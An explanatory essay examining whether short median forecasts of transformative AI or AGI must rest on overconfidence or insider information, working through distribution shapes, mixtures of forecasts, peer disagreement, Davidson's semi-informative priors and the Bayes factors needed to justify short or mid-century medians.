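# Do Short Median Forecasts of Transformative AI Require Overconfidence or Special Information?

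## What a median forecast claims and why short ones are challenged

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match people at most work, or change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They are usually reported as a single year, and that year is usually a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Over the past five years or so, many of these medians have moved from mid-century towards the present. Some forecasters now give a short median, one within about ten years of the forecast. A common objection is that nobody could know enough to make such a forecast, so the forecaster must be overconfident or have inside knowledge.

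Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is probably the best-known forecaster with a short median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord sets out Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's median is 2030. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050.

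### Reading the forecast

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution, which spreads 100 percentage points over all the dates on which the event might happen. The peak, or mode, is the year with the most points. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%. Kokotajlo's peak comes before his median because the event can't happen in the past but could happen very late, which gives his distribution a long tail of late dates.

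Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, so we can calculate the hazard for each term. This is the chance that the event happens during the term if it hasn't happened by the start. It equals the chance that the event happens during the term divided by the chance that it hasn't happened before the term starts. For the term that begins in January 2029, the hazard is 35% divided by 72%, or 49%.

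| Period | Share of the forecast | Chance if still waiting at the start | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | not applicable | below 7% up to 2050 |

So Kokotajlo never expects the event in the coming year. His yearly chance rises to around one in seven and then falls. This fall is what one would expect from a forecaster who is unsure which account of AI progress is right. If present methods are enough, the event will probably come soon. Each year that passes without it makes it more likely that they are not enough, in which case the event could be a long way off.

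"2030" is a poor summary of this distribution, because the four-year term that contains the median holds only 35% of the probability. Ord objects that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. He imagines a policymaker who hears the whole distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than the single number.

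Confusion between the peak and the median of a forecast has already led to misleading news reports. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the earlier year because it was still his modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying. When the team published new forecasts some months later, several newspapers reported a large delay. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared an old peak with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than the headlines implied.

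Kokotajlo has since moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for this kind of AI about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at 35–65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The distribution Ord describes put that chance below 27%. That distribution therefore no longer represents Kokotajlo's view, but it still shows what a median near 2030 commits a forecaster to.

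### What the date is a date of

Two people can give different years and agree about everything, because they are dating different events. Four terms cover most of the published forecasts.

The term *transformative AI* comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky defined it by its effect to include systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough. Other authors use different thresholds. Ord, for example, means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

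*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive work, but the exact threshold varies a good deal between definitions. Kokotajlo's requires AI to match top experts at virtually everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, requires human-level performance on most economically valuable work.

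In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues define *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They define *full automation of labour* as the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An older survey used the term HLMI for a much weaker system, one that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

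Those last two show how much a definition can move a date. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by language models and checked by people, attribute the gap to deployment, because machines might be able to do the work long before firms hand it to them. But "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them, and a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from beliefs about AI, so a critic who compares Kokotajlo's 2030 with 2116 has not yet shown a disagreement of 86 years.

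A forecast can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasters have given dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not settled whether to account for government intervention, and some of them were leaving it out. If there is any real chance of a slowdown, the conditional median will be earlier than the unconditional one.

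### Three ways for a forecast to be wrong

The word "overconfident" gets used for several faults, and a short median can have any of them without the others.

A forecaster who puts 80% on 2028 to 2030 claims to know the date within about three years. That interval is too narrow, because over many such forecasts the truth would fall outside it far more often than one time in five. Kokotajlo's interval is more than twenty years wide, so he isn't claiming to know the year, though the interval might still be too narrow (Ord's runs from 3 years to 100).

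A forecast can be overconfident because its probabilities are too extreme. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". That is a much stronger claim than a median of 2030, which allows an even chance of a later date. The model in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. Brendan Halstead judged these probabilities too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

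Narrow intervals and extreme probabilities often go together, but not always. Suppose someone is 95% sure AGI will not arrive before 2045 and has no idea what happens after that. Their interval might be 150 years wide, yet they have made a very confident claim about the next two decades.

The third fault is bias, where the whole distribution sits too early or too late, whatever its width. Karnofsky listed reasons to expect bias in both directions among the researchers who answer surveys. Their dates may be too early because people who engage with questions about AI timelines may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology. They may also extrapolate from past progress without allowing for the growing amount of money and number of people in the field, which would make their dates too late.

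Current arguments about forecasters' records are mostly about bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues nearly the opposite, that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google fall well short of what *AI 2027* and extrapolated benchmarks predicted. Both can be right, since a system may beat expectations on tests and disappoint at messy work. A forecaster who turns out to be several years early was wrong about AI, but that alone doesn't show that their stated uncertainty was too small.

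### The objection and its mirror image

With those distinctions in place, the objection to short medians can be written out as an argument:

1. The evidence open to everyone leaves the date of human-level or transformative AI very uncertain.
2. Uncertainty of that kind supports only a late median, or a forecast too vague to have one.
3. So anyone with a short median has gone beyond what ordinary uncertainty supports.
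4. Only two things could take a forecaster that far: more confidence than the evidence warrants, or special information, meaning evidence that bears on the date and that the public cannot see.
5. So a short median rests on overconfidence or on special information.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, and AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 that its members "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

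The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has some merit. Forecasters with short medians use a mild form of it themselves. Halstead holds that unknown unknowns should shift the median later, because a model of AI progress is more likely to omit a real obstacle than to include a false one. Eli Lifland made the same adjustment in 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for an AI somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder and he said 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right. By November, new evidence had moved him the other way, and he and his colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a higher bar, to arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. But both allowances for unknowns were small. Even after lowering his probability, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, so his median was still short.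 It takes a further argument to show that only a late date is defensible, rather than that forecasters should add a year or two for what their models have missed.

Premise 4 leaves out two possibilities. A forecaster might reach a short median because the public evidence is strong enough to support it, or might misread the public evidence and end up with a biased date. Neither case involves overconfidence in the strict sense or special information.

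There is some basis for suspecting special information, though. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, and he admitted that his view drew on many undocumented conversations, which readers couldn't check. Many of these were with three researchers who were close friends, including Amodei. Ten years later, the largest single influence on the November forecast was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence for one of its main judgements, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

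The same kind of argument works against long medians, because someone who doesn't know the date also doesn't know that it is far away. If the yearly chance stays constant, a median of 2070 held in 2026 implies a chance of about 1.6% a year, or about 6% over the four years to 2030. A figure that low also needs support, such as a reason to think that present methods will stall or that a missing ingredient will take decades to find. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he calls it a clear mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as too small to act on. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he isn't defending the shortest dates.

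The argument against later medians has the same weakness as the argument against short ones, because a later median doesn't by itself rule out the near future. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he still gives about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on four questions. The first is whether a short median implies a narrow forecast. If it doesn't, premise 2 loses much of its appeal. The second is how much evidence it would take to move someone who knew almost nothing about AI to a short median. The third is whether that evidence is public or the case depends on what people inside the laboratories have seen. The fourth is whether the people who hold short medians have a good record. This is the hardest to answer because the event they are forecasting hasn't happened, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved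 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

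## Whether a short median requires a narrow distribution

A forecaster can move a median earlier without narrowing the distribution around it, as a pair of hypothetical forecasts shows. The objection's second premise is that deep uncertainty supports only a late median, or a forecast too vague to have one. That would be true if an earlier median required a narrower distribution.

Both are lognormal distributions, a common choice for waiting times. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative and has a long late tail. The distribution is fully determined by its median, which sets the location, and its log-spread, σ, which sets the width. σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. The 80% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.28σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.28σ).

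The factor is almost 5 for the forecast with a 4-year median, where σ is 1.25, and 1.9 for the forecast with a 20-year median, where σ is 0.5.

| | 4-year forecast | 20-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 0.8 to 20 years | 10.5 to 38 years |
| Length of the interval | 19 years | 27 years |
| Late end divided by early end | 25 | 3.6 |
| Chance of a wait within a quarter of the median | 16% (3 to 5 years) | 39% (15 to 25 years) |

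The forecaster with a 4-year median gives a higher probability to a wait of more than ten years (23%) than the forecaster with a 20-year median gives to a wait of less than ten years (8%).

Which forecaster is more confident depends on whether uncertainty is measured in years or in ratios. The 4-year forecaster's interval is shorter in years, but the 20-year forecaster claims to know the wait to within a factor of two either way, while the 4-year forecaster allows a factor of five. Neither scale is the correct one. Years matter to someone deciding whether to start a PhD, while ratios suit a forecaster who is mainly unsure how fast progress will be, because if progress is half as fast as expected, every wait doubles.

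A short median can come with a narrow distribution. If the median stays at 4 years but σ is cut to 0.2, the 80% interval shrinks to between 3.1 and 5.2 years, with almost no chance of a wait beyond ten. The objection would apply to that forecast unless the forecaster had remarkable evidence. But the wider forecast has the same median, so a critic who knows only the median can't tell whether the objection applies.

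Real forecasts show the same pattern as the invented pair. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when computers could train an AI comparable to the human brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute that followed, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those dates were 11 and 32 years away, so her median was about three times as distant as her 10% date. In the Kokotajlo distribution from the previous section, the median was four times as distant as the 10% date. By this ratio, Kokotajlo's short forecast was wider on the early side than Cotra's long one, even though his two dates were only three years apart and hers were 21 years apart.

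### What a distant median claims

The objection also applies to long medians, since they imply that transformative AI is probably not coming soon. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 20 years implies a chance of about 3.4% a year, and a median of 4 years implies about 16%.

A short median does express confidence that AI won't arrive late, but whether it expresses more confidence than a long median depends on the period being forecast. For the next year, a forecaster with a 20-year median is more confident, giving about a 97% chance that AI won't arrive, compared with 84% for a forecaster with a 4-year median. For the next ten years, the forecaster with the 4-year median is more confident, giving an 82% chance that AI will arrive, while the other gives a 71% chance that it won't.

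When a forecast has a late median, the probability it gives to the near term depends on its width. In the lognormal 20-year forecast above, the chance of arrival within four years is below one in a thousand, which would take extraordinary knowledge to justify. With the same median and a constant yearly rate of arrival, the chance is 13%. With a lognormal forecast and a log-spread of 2, it is 21%, and the 80% interval runs from about 18 months to 260 years. The objection therefore applies to long forecasts too, but mainly to those that treat the near term as negligible.

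Over unlimited time, no forecast represents knowing nothing, so the dispute can't be settled by counting any departure from such a forecast as confidence. Giving every year equal probability fails because there are infinitely many years, so the total would exceed 100% if each year's probability were positive and would be 0% if it were zero.

If a forecaster spreads probability evenly up to a cut-off, the cut-off determines the median. A 10-year cut-off gives a median of 5 years, and a 1,000-year cut-off gives 500. Even if everyone accepts a cut-off of 100 years, the forecaster still has to choose a scale. Giving every year equal weight puts the median at 50 years, while giving every doubling of the wait equal weight, starting from one year, puts it at 10, which already counts as short.

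David Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, points out that entropy, the usual measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, has a definite value only relative to a base measure. Choosing a base measure roughly means deciding which stretches of time count as equal. Which of the two invented forecasts is more uncertain depends on that choice. If equal numbers of years count as equal, the 20-year forecast has one bit more entropy, the same increase as doubling the number of equally likely possibilities. If equal ratios count as equal, the 4-year forecast has about 1.3 bits more.

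In the same comment, posted to *davidad's shortform*, Dalrymple explains why the usual justification for equal weights does not carry over to calendar years, even though they may look like the natural choice. If you swap the labels on a shuffled pack of cards, your uncertainty is exactly the same as before, so no card deserves more weight than another. But reversing the order of the years changes the situation completely, because next year follows directly from what exists now and the year 3000 does not.

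### Should humility push a median later?

The best-known version of the claim that a short median requires a narrow distribution comes from Chris Humbali, a character Eliezer Yudkowsky invented in order to refute him. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters who predicted when AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains or with evolution, from the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. Humbali keeps interrupting on behalf of good calibration and intellectual humility. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy never argued like Humbali, but that he had met someone who found him arrogant for not moving his forecast towards Open Philanthropy's.

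Yudkowsky's own character declines to name a median and admits only that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. Humbali argues from this admission that anyone with such a median puts more probability into each year before 2050 than Open Philanthropy did, so their distribution has lower entropy. If they might be wrong, Humbali says, they should move towards higher entropy, which spreads probability into later years and makes the median later.

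The reply to Humbali is a counterexample, a forecast with a median of 50,000 years. It can be loosely justified, since our species went at least 50,000 years without building AGI and perhaps needs about as long again. This forecast has far more entropy than Open Philanthropy's, so by Humbali's rule it should be even less overconfident. But it also implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali concedes he would call overconfident.

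He then falls back on a different claim, that a median about 30 years away is as uncertain as anybody could be, because someone with a later median is saying that AGI probably won't come within 30 years, and someone with an earlier one is saying that it probably will. But this reasoning works for any number. With 10 in place of 30, it would show that a 10-year median is as uncertain as anybody could be.

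Humbali has not always favoured 2050, either. When discussing Moravec's forecast, he tells Yudkowsky to centre his uncertainty on its date of 2010. Later he wants to anchor on an estimate of all the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain. Each time he treats a prominent current estimate as what an ignorant person ought to believe. The 2050 date has since lost support too. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises much of Cotra's report but calls a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, and puts most current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AGI could still arrive in 2052. But the date's loss of support within a few years shows that it was an estimate like any other, and a forecaster who had found fault with its method had no special duty to move towards it.

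Yudkowsky asked his readers to find the flaw, and some of their answers are clearer than his. Several pointed out that a probability distribution already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, including the chance of being wrong. Asking "What if you're wrong?" adds no evidence, so it gives the forecaster no reason to change the distribution. If it did, the forecaster would have to change it every time someone asked, and would eventually reach Humbali's position without having learned anything. This argument is right about forecasters who have already accounted for the chance that they are wrong. Many haven't, and a distribution taken directly from a single model usually leaves out the chance that the model is mistaken.

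Another reader replied that a forecaster who discovers an actual error should go back towards what they would have believed without the faulty step, which is their prior. That prior need not be the forecast with the most entropy or the latest median.

A further reply is that higher entropy doesn't require a later median. Taking probability from around 2050 and spreading it over earlier years can raise a forecast's entropy and make its median earlier. Suppose someone spreads their probability evenly between 20 and 40 years from now, which puts their median at 30 years. If they become less sure and spread it evenly over the whole 40 years, the entropy rises by one bit and the median drops to 20 years.

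Humbali's position can still be reasonable, because forecasters often know more about the near future than the far future. They can examine today's systems, so they know a fair amount about the next year or two, but the far end of the forecast depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet. Suppose the evidence rules out the next two years and a forecaster spreads their probability evenly from year 2 to year 6, for a median of 4. If doubts about unknown obstacles lead them to extend the range to year 10, the median moves to 6. Many people who say that humility favours later dates probably have something like this in mind. But this argument assumes that the ignorance is mostly about the far end, and Yudkowsky asked whether doubt makes the median later without any such assumption.

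He moves his dates a little later because, in his experience, events happen later than he guesses. This corrects a bias in one direction, whereas widening the distribution around the same median makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. Increasing the log-spread of the 4-year forecast from 1.25 to 2 raises the chance of a wait beyond ten years from 23% to 32%, and the chance of arrival within one year from 13% to 24%.

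### When doubt does move a median

General doubt becomes something a forecaster can calculate with once they say what they would believe if their own model failed. Suppose the 4-year forecaster has 60% confidence in their model. If it is wrong, they would fall back on a constant yearly chance of about 1%, which has a median of 70 years. To combine the two, take the chance each forecast gives by a certain date, multiply it by that forecast's weight, and add the results. For ten years from now:

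0.6 × 76.8% + 0.4 × 9.4% = 46.1% + 3.8% = 49.9%

So the combined median is about 10 years. Humility has moved it six years later, to the edge of what counts as short. (Averaging the two medians with the same weights would give about 30 years, which is a mistake, because most of the probability in the 4-year forecast still falls within the first decade.)

Mixing forecasts can move the median earlier as well as later. Giving 60% of the weight to the 70-year forecast and 40% to the 4-year forecast lowers the median from 70 years to about 25.

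| Weight on the other forecast | Median, starting from 4 years | Median, starting from 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 70 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 60 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 48 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 36 |
| 40% | 10 | 25 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |

A 20% allowance for doubt shifts the 4-year median by less than two years and the 70-year median by about 22 years, though the two shifts are nearly equal in proportion. The small figures near the top of the middle column also fit the modest allowances that Lifland and Halstead made for unknown obstacles.

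Allowing for model error has raised the near-term probability of AGI in at least one published forecast. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in roughly the next 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075, mainly because the field still seems to lack some of the ideas it would need. The author adds that the near-term figure would be lower without an allowance for the model being wrong. If someone starts with a very low chance of early arrival, such an allowance has to raise it.

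The 1% yearly chance is only an illustration of a fallback, and someone who reasoned from how long the field has existed might choose a different figure. If the fallback median were 4 years or less, doubt would not move the 4-year forecast later.

### Disagreement among informed people

Toby Ord's case for broad forecasts is a version of this mixing, with other people's models as the alternatives. In his Forethought essay, he argues that forecasters should use a broad distribution because experts persistently disagree. Smart, well-informed people give dates that differ by decades. To settle on a narrow range of years, a forecaster would have to think it very unlikely that some of these people see the matter more clearly, but among genuine peers that happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence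 and rules of thumb.

Ord adds that many people on each side hold broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions had the same general shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks combining the three would give a reasonable forecast. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

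Ord follows this advice in his own forecast. His 80% interval of 3 to 100 years runs from a quarter of the median wait, which is about 12 years, to more than eight times that wait, so it is lopsided even on a ratio scale. Ord points out that two claims people often treat as conflicting are both true on a distribution like his: AI has a decent chance of transforming the world within a few years, and it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. He suspects that some of the public disagreement over timelines consists of people describing different parts of the same broad forecast.

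Ord's argument from humility supports a broad distribution, but it doesn't by itself imply his median of 2038, which falls just outside the ten-year line. The median of a mixture always lies between the earliest and latest medians that go into it, so the date one gets by deferring to informed people depends on whom one chooses, and it moves when their forecasts do. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on how much the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. Before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and a long one meant no sign of AGI within 30. Now many people in the long camp expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Someone who faithfully averaged informed opinion would have a much earlier median today than a few years ago.

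The argument also gives forecasters with the earliest and latest dates a reason to move toward the middle. It counts most heavily against near-certainty, such as Amodei's about 2030. It doesn't count against a short median in a forecast that already gives substantial probability to long timelines.

### Who counts as a peer

Ord's argument depends on treating the disputants as peers, meaning people about as likely as oneself to be right, which Yudkowsky refuses to do. Asked why he won't move even slightly towards other people's dates, his character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* replies that he saw the importance of AGI long before most of those now arguing with him. He will listen to their arguments, but their disagreement alone doesn't sway him. This is weak as a general policy because people who are wrong can adopt it too. Recognizing the importance of AI early is also different from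 being good at predicting when it will arrive, and Yudkowsky admits that as a teenager he had a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005".

Yudkowsky's objection to particular methods is much better. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose somebody predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Nobody would give that prediction a 5% weight out of respect for the forecaster, because brains and computers plainly use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts based on the brain's computation fail for the same reason. Whether or not he is right, the example shows that a forecaster can dismiss someone's estimate entirely and still be very unsure of the date.

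If ten people hold similar medians because they all read the same report, or because each defers to the other nine, their forecasts count as closer to one opinion than to ten. This applies equally to a circle of friends in San Francisco who all expect AGI in 2029 and to a profession in which everyone repeats that it is decades away. Understanding AI is also a different skill from forecasting dates, so the people who best understand what current systems lack may be poor at using that knowledge to predict a year.

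These objections are good reasons for unequal weights. They would defeat Ord's conclusion only if they drove the weight on everyone else close to zero, because it takes much less disagreement to broaden a forecast than to make its median late. If the 70-year forecast gets a weight of 20% and the 4-year forecast gets 80%, the late end of the 80% interval moves from 20 years to about 77, while the median moves only from 4 years to 5.7. Moving the median to ten years would take a weight of about 40% on the 70-year forecast, and disagreement alone doesn't justify that much weight without good enough evidence behind it.

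## What someone with almost no information about AI should expect

To judge how much evidence a short median needs, we have to choose what a forecaster would believe without that evidence. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, does this with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year they receive a note saying how many people work on AI, how much computing power the field uses, and whether anyone has built AGI, which no one has so far. The forecast this person should make is a prior, and the further it is from a short median, the stronger the remaining evidence must be to justify that median.

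### Seventy failures in a row

The simplest such forecast uses the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. For AI, each year since 1956 counts as one attempt to build AGI. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and starts by treating all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

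For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all the possible values of p is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + k failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next k attempts fail, given that the first n did:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

The years from 1956 to 2025 count as 70 failed attempts to build AGI. The chance that the next ten attempts also fail is 71/81, or about 88%, which leaves about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. The median is 71 years away, because 71/(71 + 71) is one half. The forecast is extremely broad, with an 80% interval from 8 years to about 640.

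The astrophysicist Richard Gott's argument from elapsed time gives nearly the same numbers and does not involve attempts. AI research has gone 70 years without AGI. If we have no reason to think we are seeing this period at a special moment, we are equally likely to be at any point in it. There is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case the period will last at least another 70 years. It will end within ten years only if we are in its last eighth, which has a 12.5% chance.

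Both arguments leave out what we know about how long such things usually last. The Open Philanthropy edition of Davidson's report gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. That is a bad guess because most buildings last much longer.

Gott's reasoning can also give a short median. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the same report, applies the reasoning to people instead of years. If the number of observers grows exponentially, a randomly chosen observer will probably live near the end of the period, and the median is one doubling away. The report's main estimate is that the number of AI researchers grows 11% a year, at which rate one doubling takes less than seven years.

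But this version gives the same answer every year while the growth continues. Someone who used it in 2000 with the same growth rate would have expected AGI by about 2007. It works well only if you score it by person rather than by year, since about half of everyone who ever joins the field would join in its last seven years. A forecaster has no obvious reason to think of themselves as a random draw from that group. Still, the median depends on what one counts, as it did in the earlier choice between years and doublings.

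### Adding a little information

If each year of research counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule initially gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would reject those odds. Counting each month as an attempt instead raises the ten-year figure to 99%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated attempts but adds some common knowledge about research, and calls the result a semi-informative prior. It has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The start date determines how many failures to count. The trial definition determines what counts as an attempt. The number of "virtual successes", which he usually sets to one, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability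 of 1/N, the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and 70 failures bring its yearly chance down from 1/2 to 1/72. If N is 300, the same failures only bring it down from 1/300 to 1/370. (The 1% yearly chance used as a fallback in the earlier mixture example lies between these two.)

So the first-trial probability matters a lot, and Davidson has to estimate it by comparing AGI with other things.

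| Comparison | Suggested chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

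The first comparison draws on 11 successful research efforts that took a median of 75 years, and Davidson allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. The second checks the method. If the method gave high odds to every grand project now under way, it would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone has seen. The conjectures have the best data but probably resemble AGI least. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his central estimate of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of research.

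As of 2020, that central estimate gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The ends of his range gave 1.5% and 9%.

The start date matters much less, provided each year is weighted by economic growth. We should weight years this way because a year of the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year of the twentieth century. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, gives about 220 weighted trials before 1956 and lowers the 4% to 2.7%. Counting every year equally would give thousands of failures and lower it to 0.2%. Starting in 2000, when roughly brain-scale computing first became affordable, raises the 4% only to 4.8%.

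Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect. Instead of a year, a trial can be a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. A faster-growing field then has more trials each year. The Open Philanthropy report compares growth of about 11% a year in AI with 4.3% for American research as a whole, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. This definition gives a chance of about 15%, though the answer depends on future spending. Under one set of assumptions, the chance is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

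Davidson's overall forecast combines these versions. He starts with equal weights on years, research and computing power, plus a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and then lowers the weight of any version in which AGI was likely to exist by 2020. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives the results for three dates.

| AGI by the end of | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
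| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Even the report's high estimate of the chance of AGI this century is below 50%. The report also gives an estimate for people who were sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025, and who turned out to be right. For them, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, calls the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", and so there is no sensible probability to give it. Davidson concedes that AI research isn't really a series of identical attempts, but replies that his results depend mainly on his inputs and that other models with similar inputs give similar answers. That is a fair defence of the distribution's shape, but not of the first-trial probability, which he chose largely by judgement.

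The model is more useful for testing the common argument that decades of failure show AGI is far away. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those failures have hardly changed the estimate. Almost all of the pessimism comes from assuming, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take centuries. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% therefore has to defend that assumption rather than point to the years that have passed.

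### How much evidence a short median needs

Bayes' theorem turns the gap between a prior and a short median into a number:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives within the period than if it doesn't. Under Laplace's rule, the odds of AGI within ten years are 10 to 71, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 7.1 would raise them to even. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the odds are 10 to 369 and the required factor is 37.

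| Prior, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years | Factor for a 4-year median | Factor for a 10-year median | Factor for a median of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 12% | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 5.6% | 42 | 17 | 7 |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 2.6% | 92 | 37 | 15 |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 267 | 107 | 45 |

Davidson's mixed forecast falls between these rows. Starting from 4.6% by 2036, it takes a factor of about 21 to reach 50%.

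In each row, halving the wait doubles the factor. From the 1/300 prior, a median of 2050 requires a factor of 15, compared with 37 for a ten-year median. So forecasters with mid-century medians also need strong evidence, even though their forecasts sound cautious.

A factor of 37 is not large by everyday standards. The chance that a stranger's birthday is 9 March is about 1 in 365. If she tells you it is and you become 95% sure, her remark has raised the odds by a factor of nearly 7,000. You can rely on her remark because you know that people seldom lie about their birthdays, but nobody has a comparable record of how AI looks ten years before AGI as opposed to fifty.

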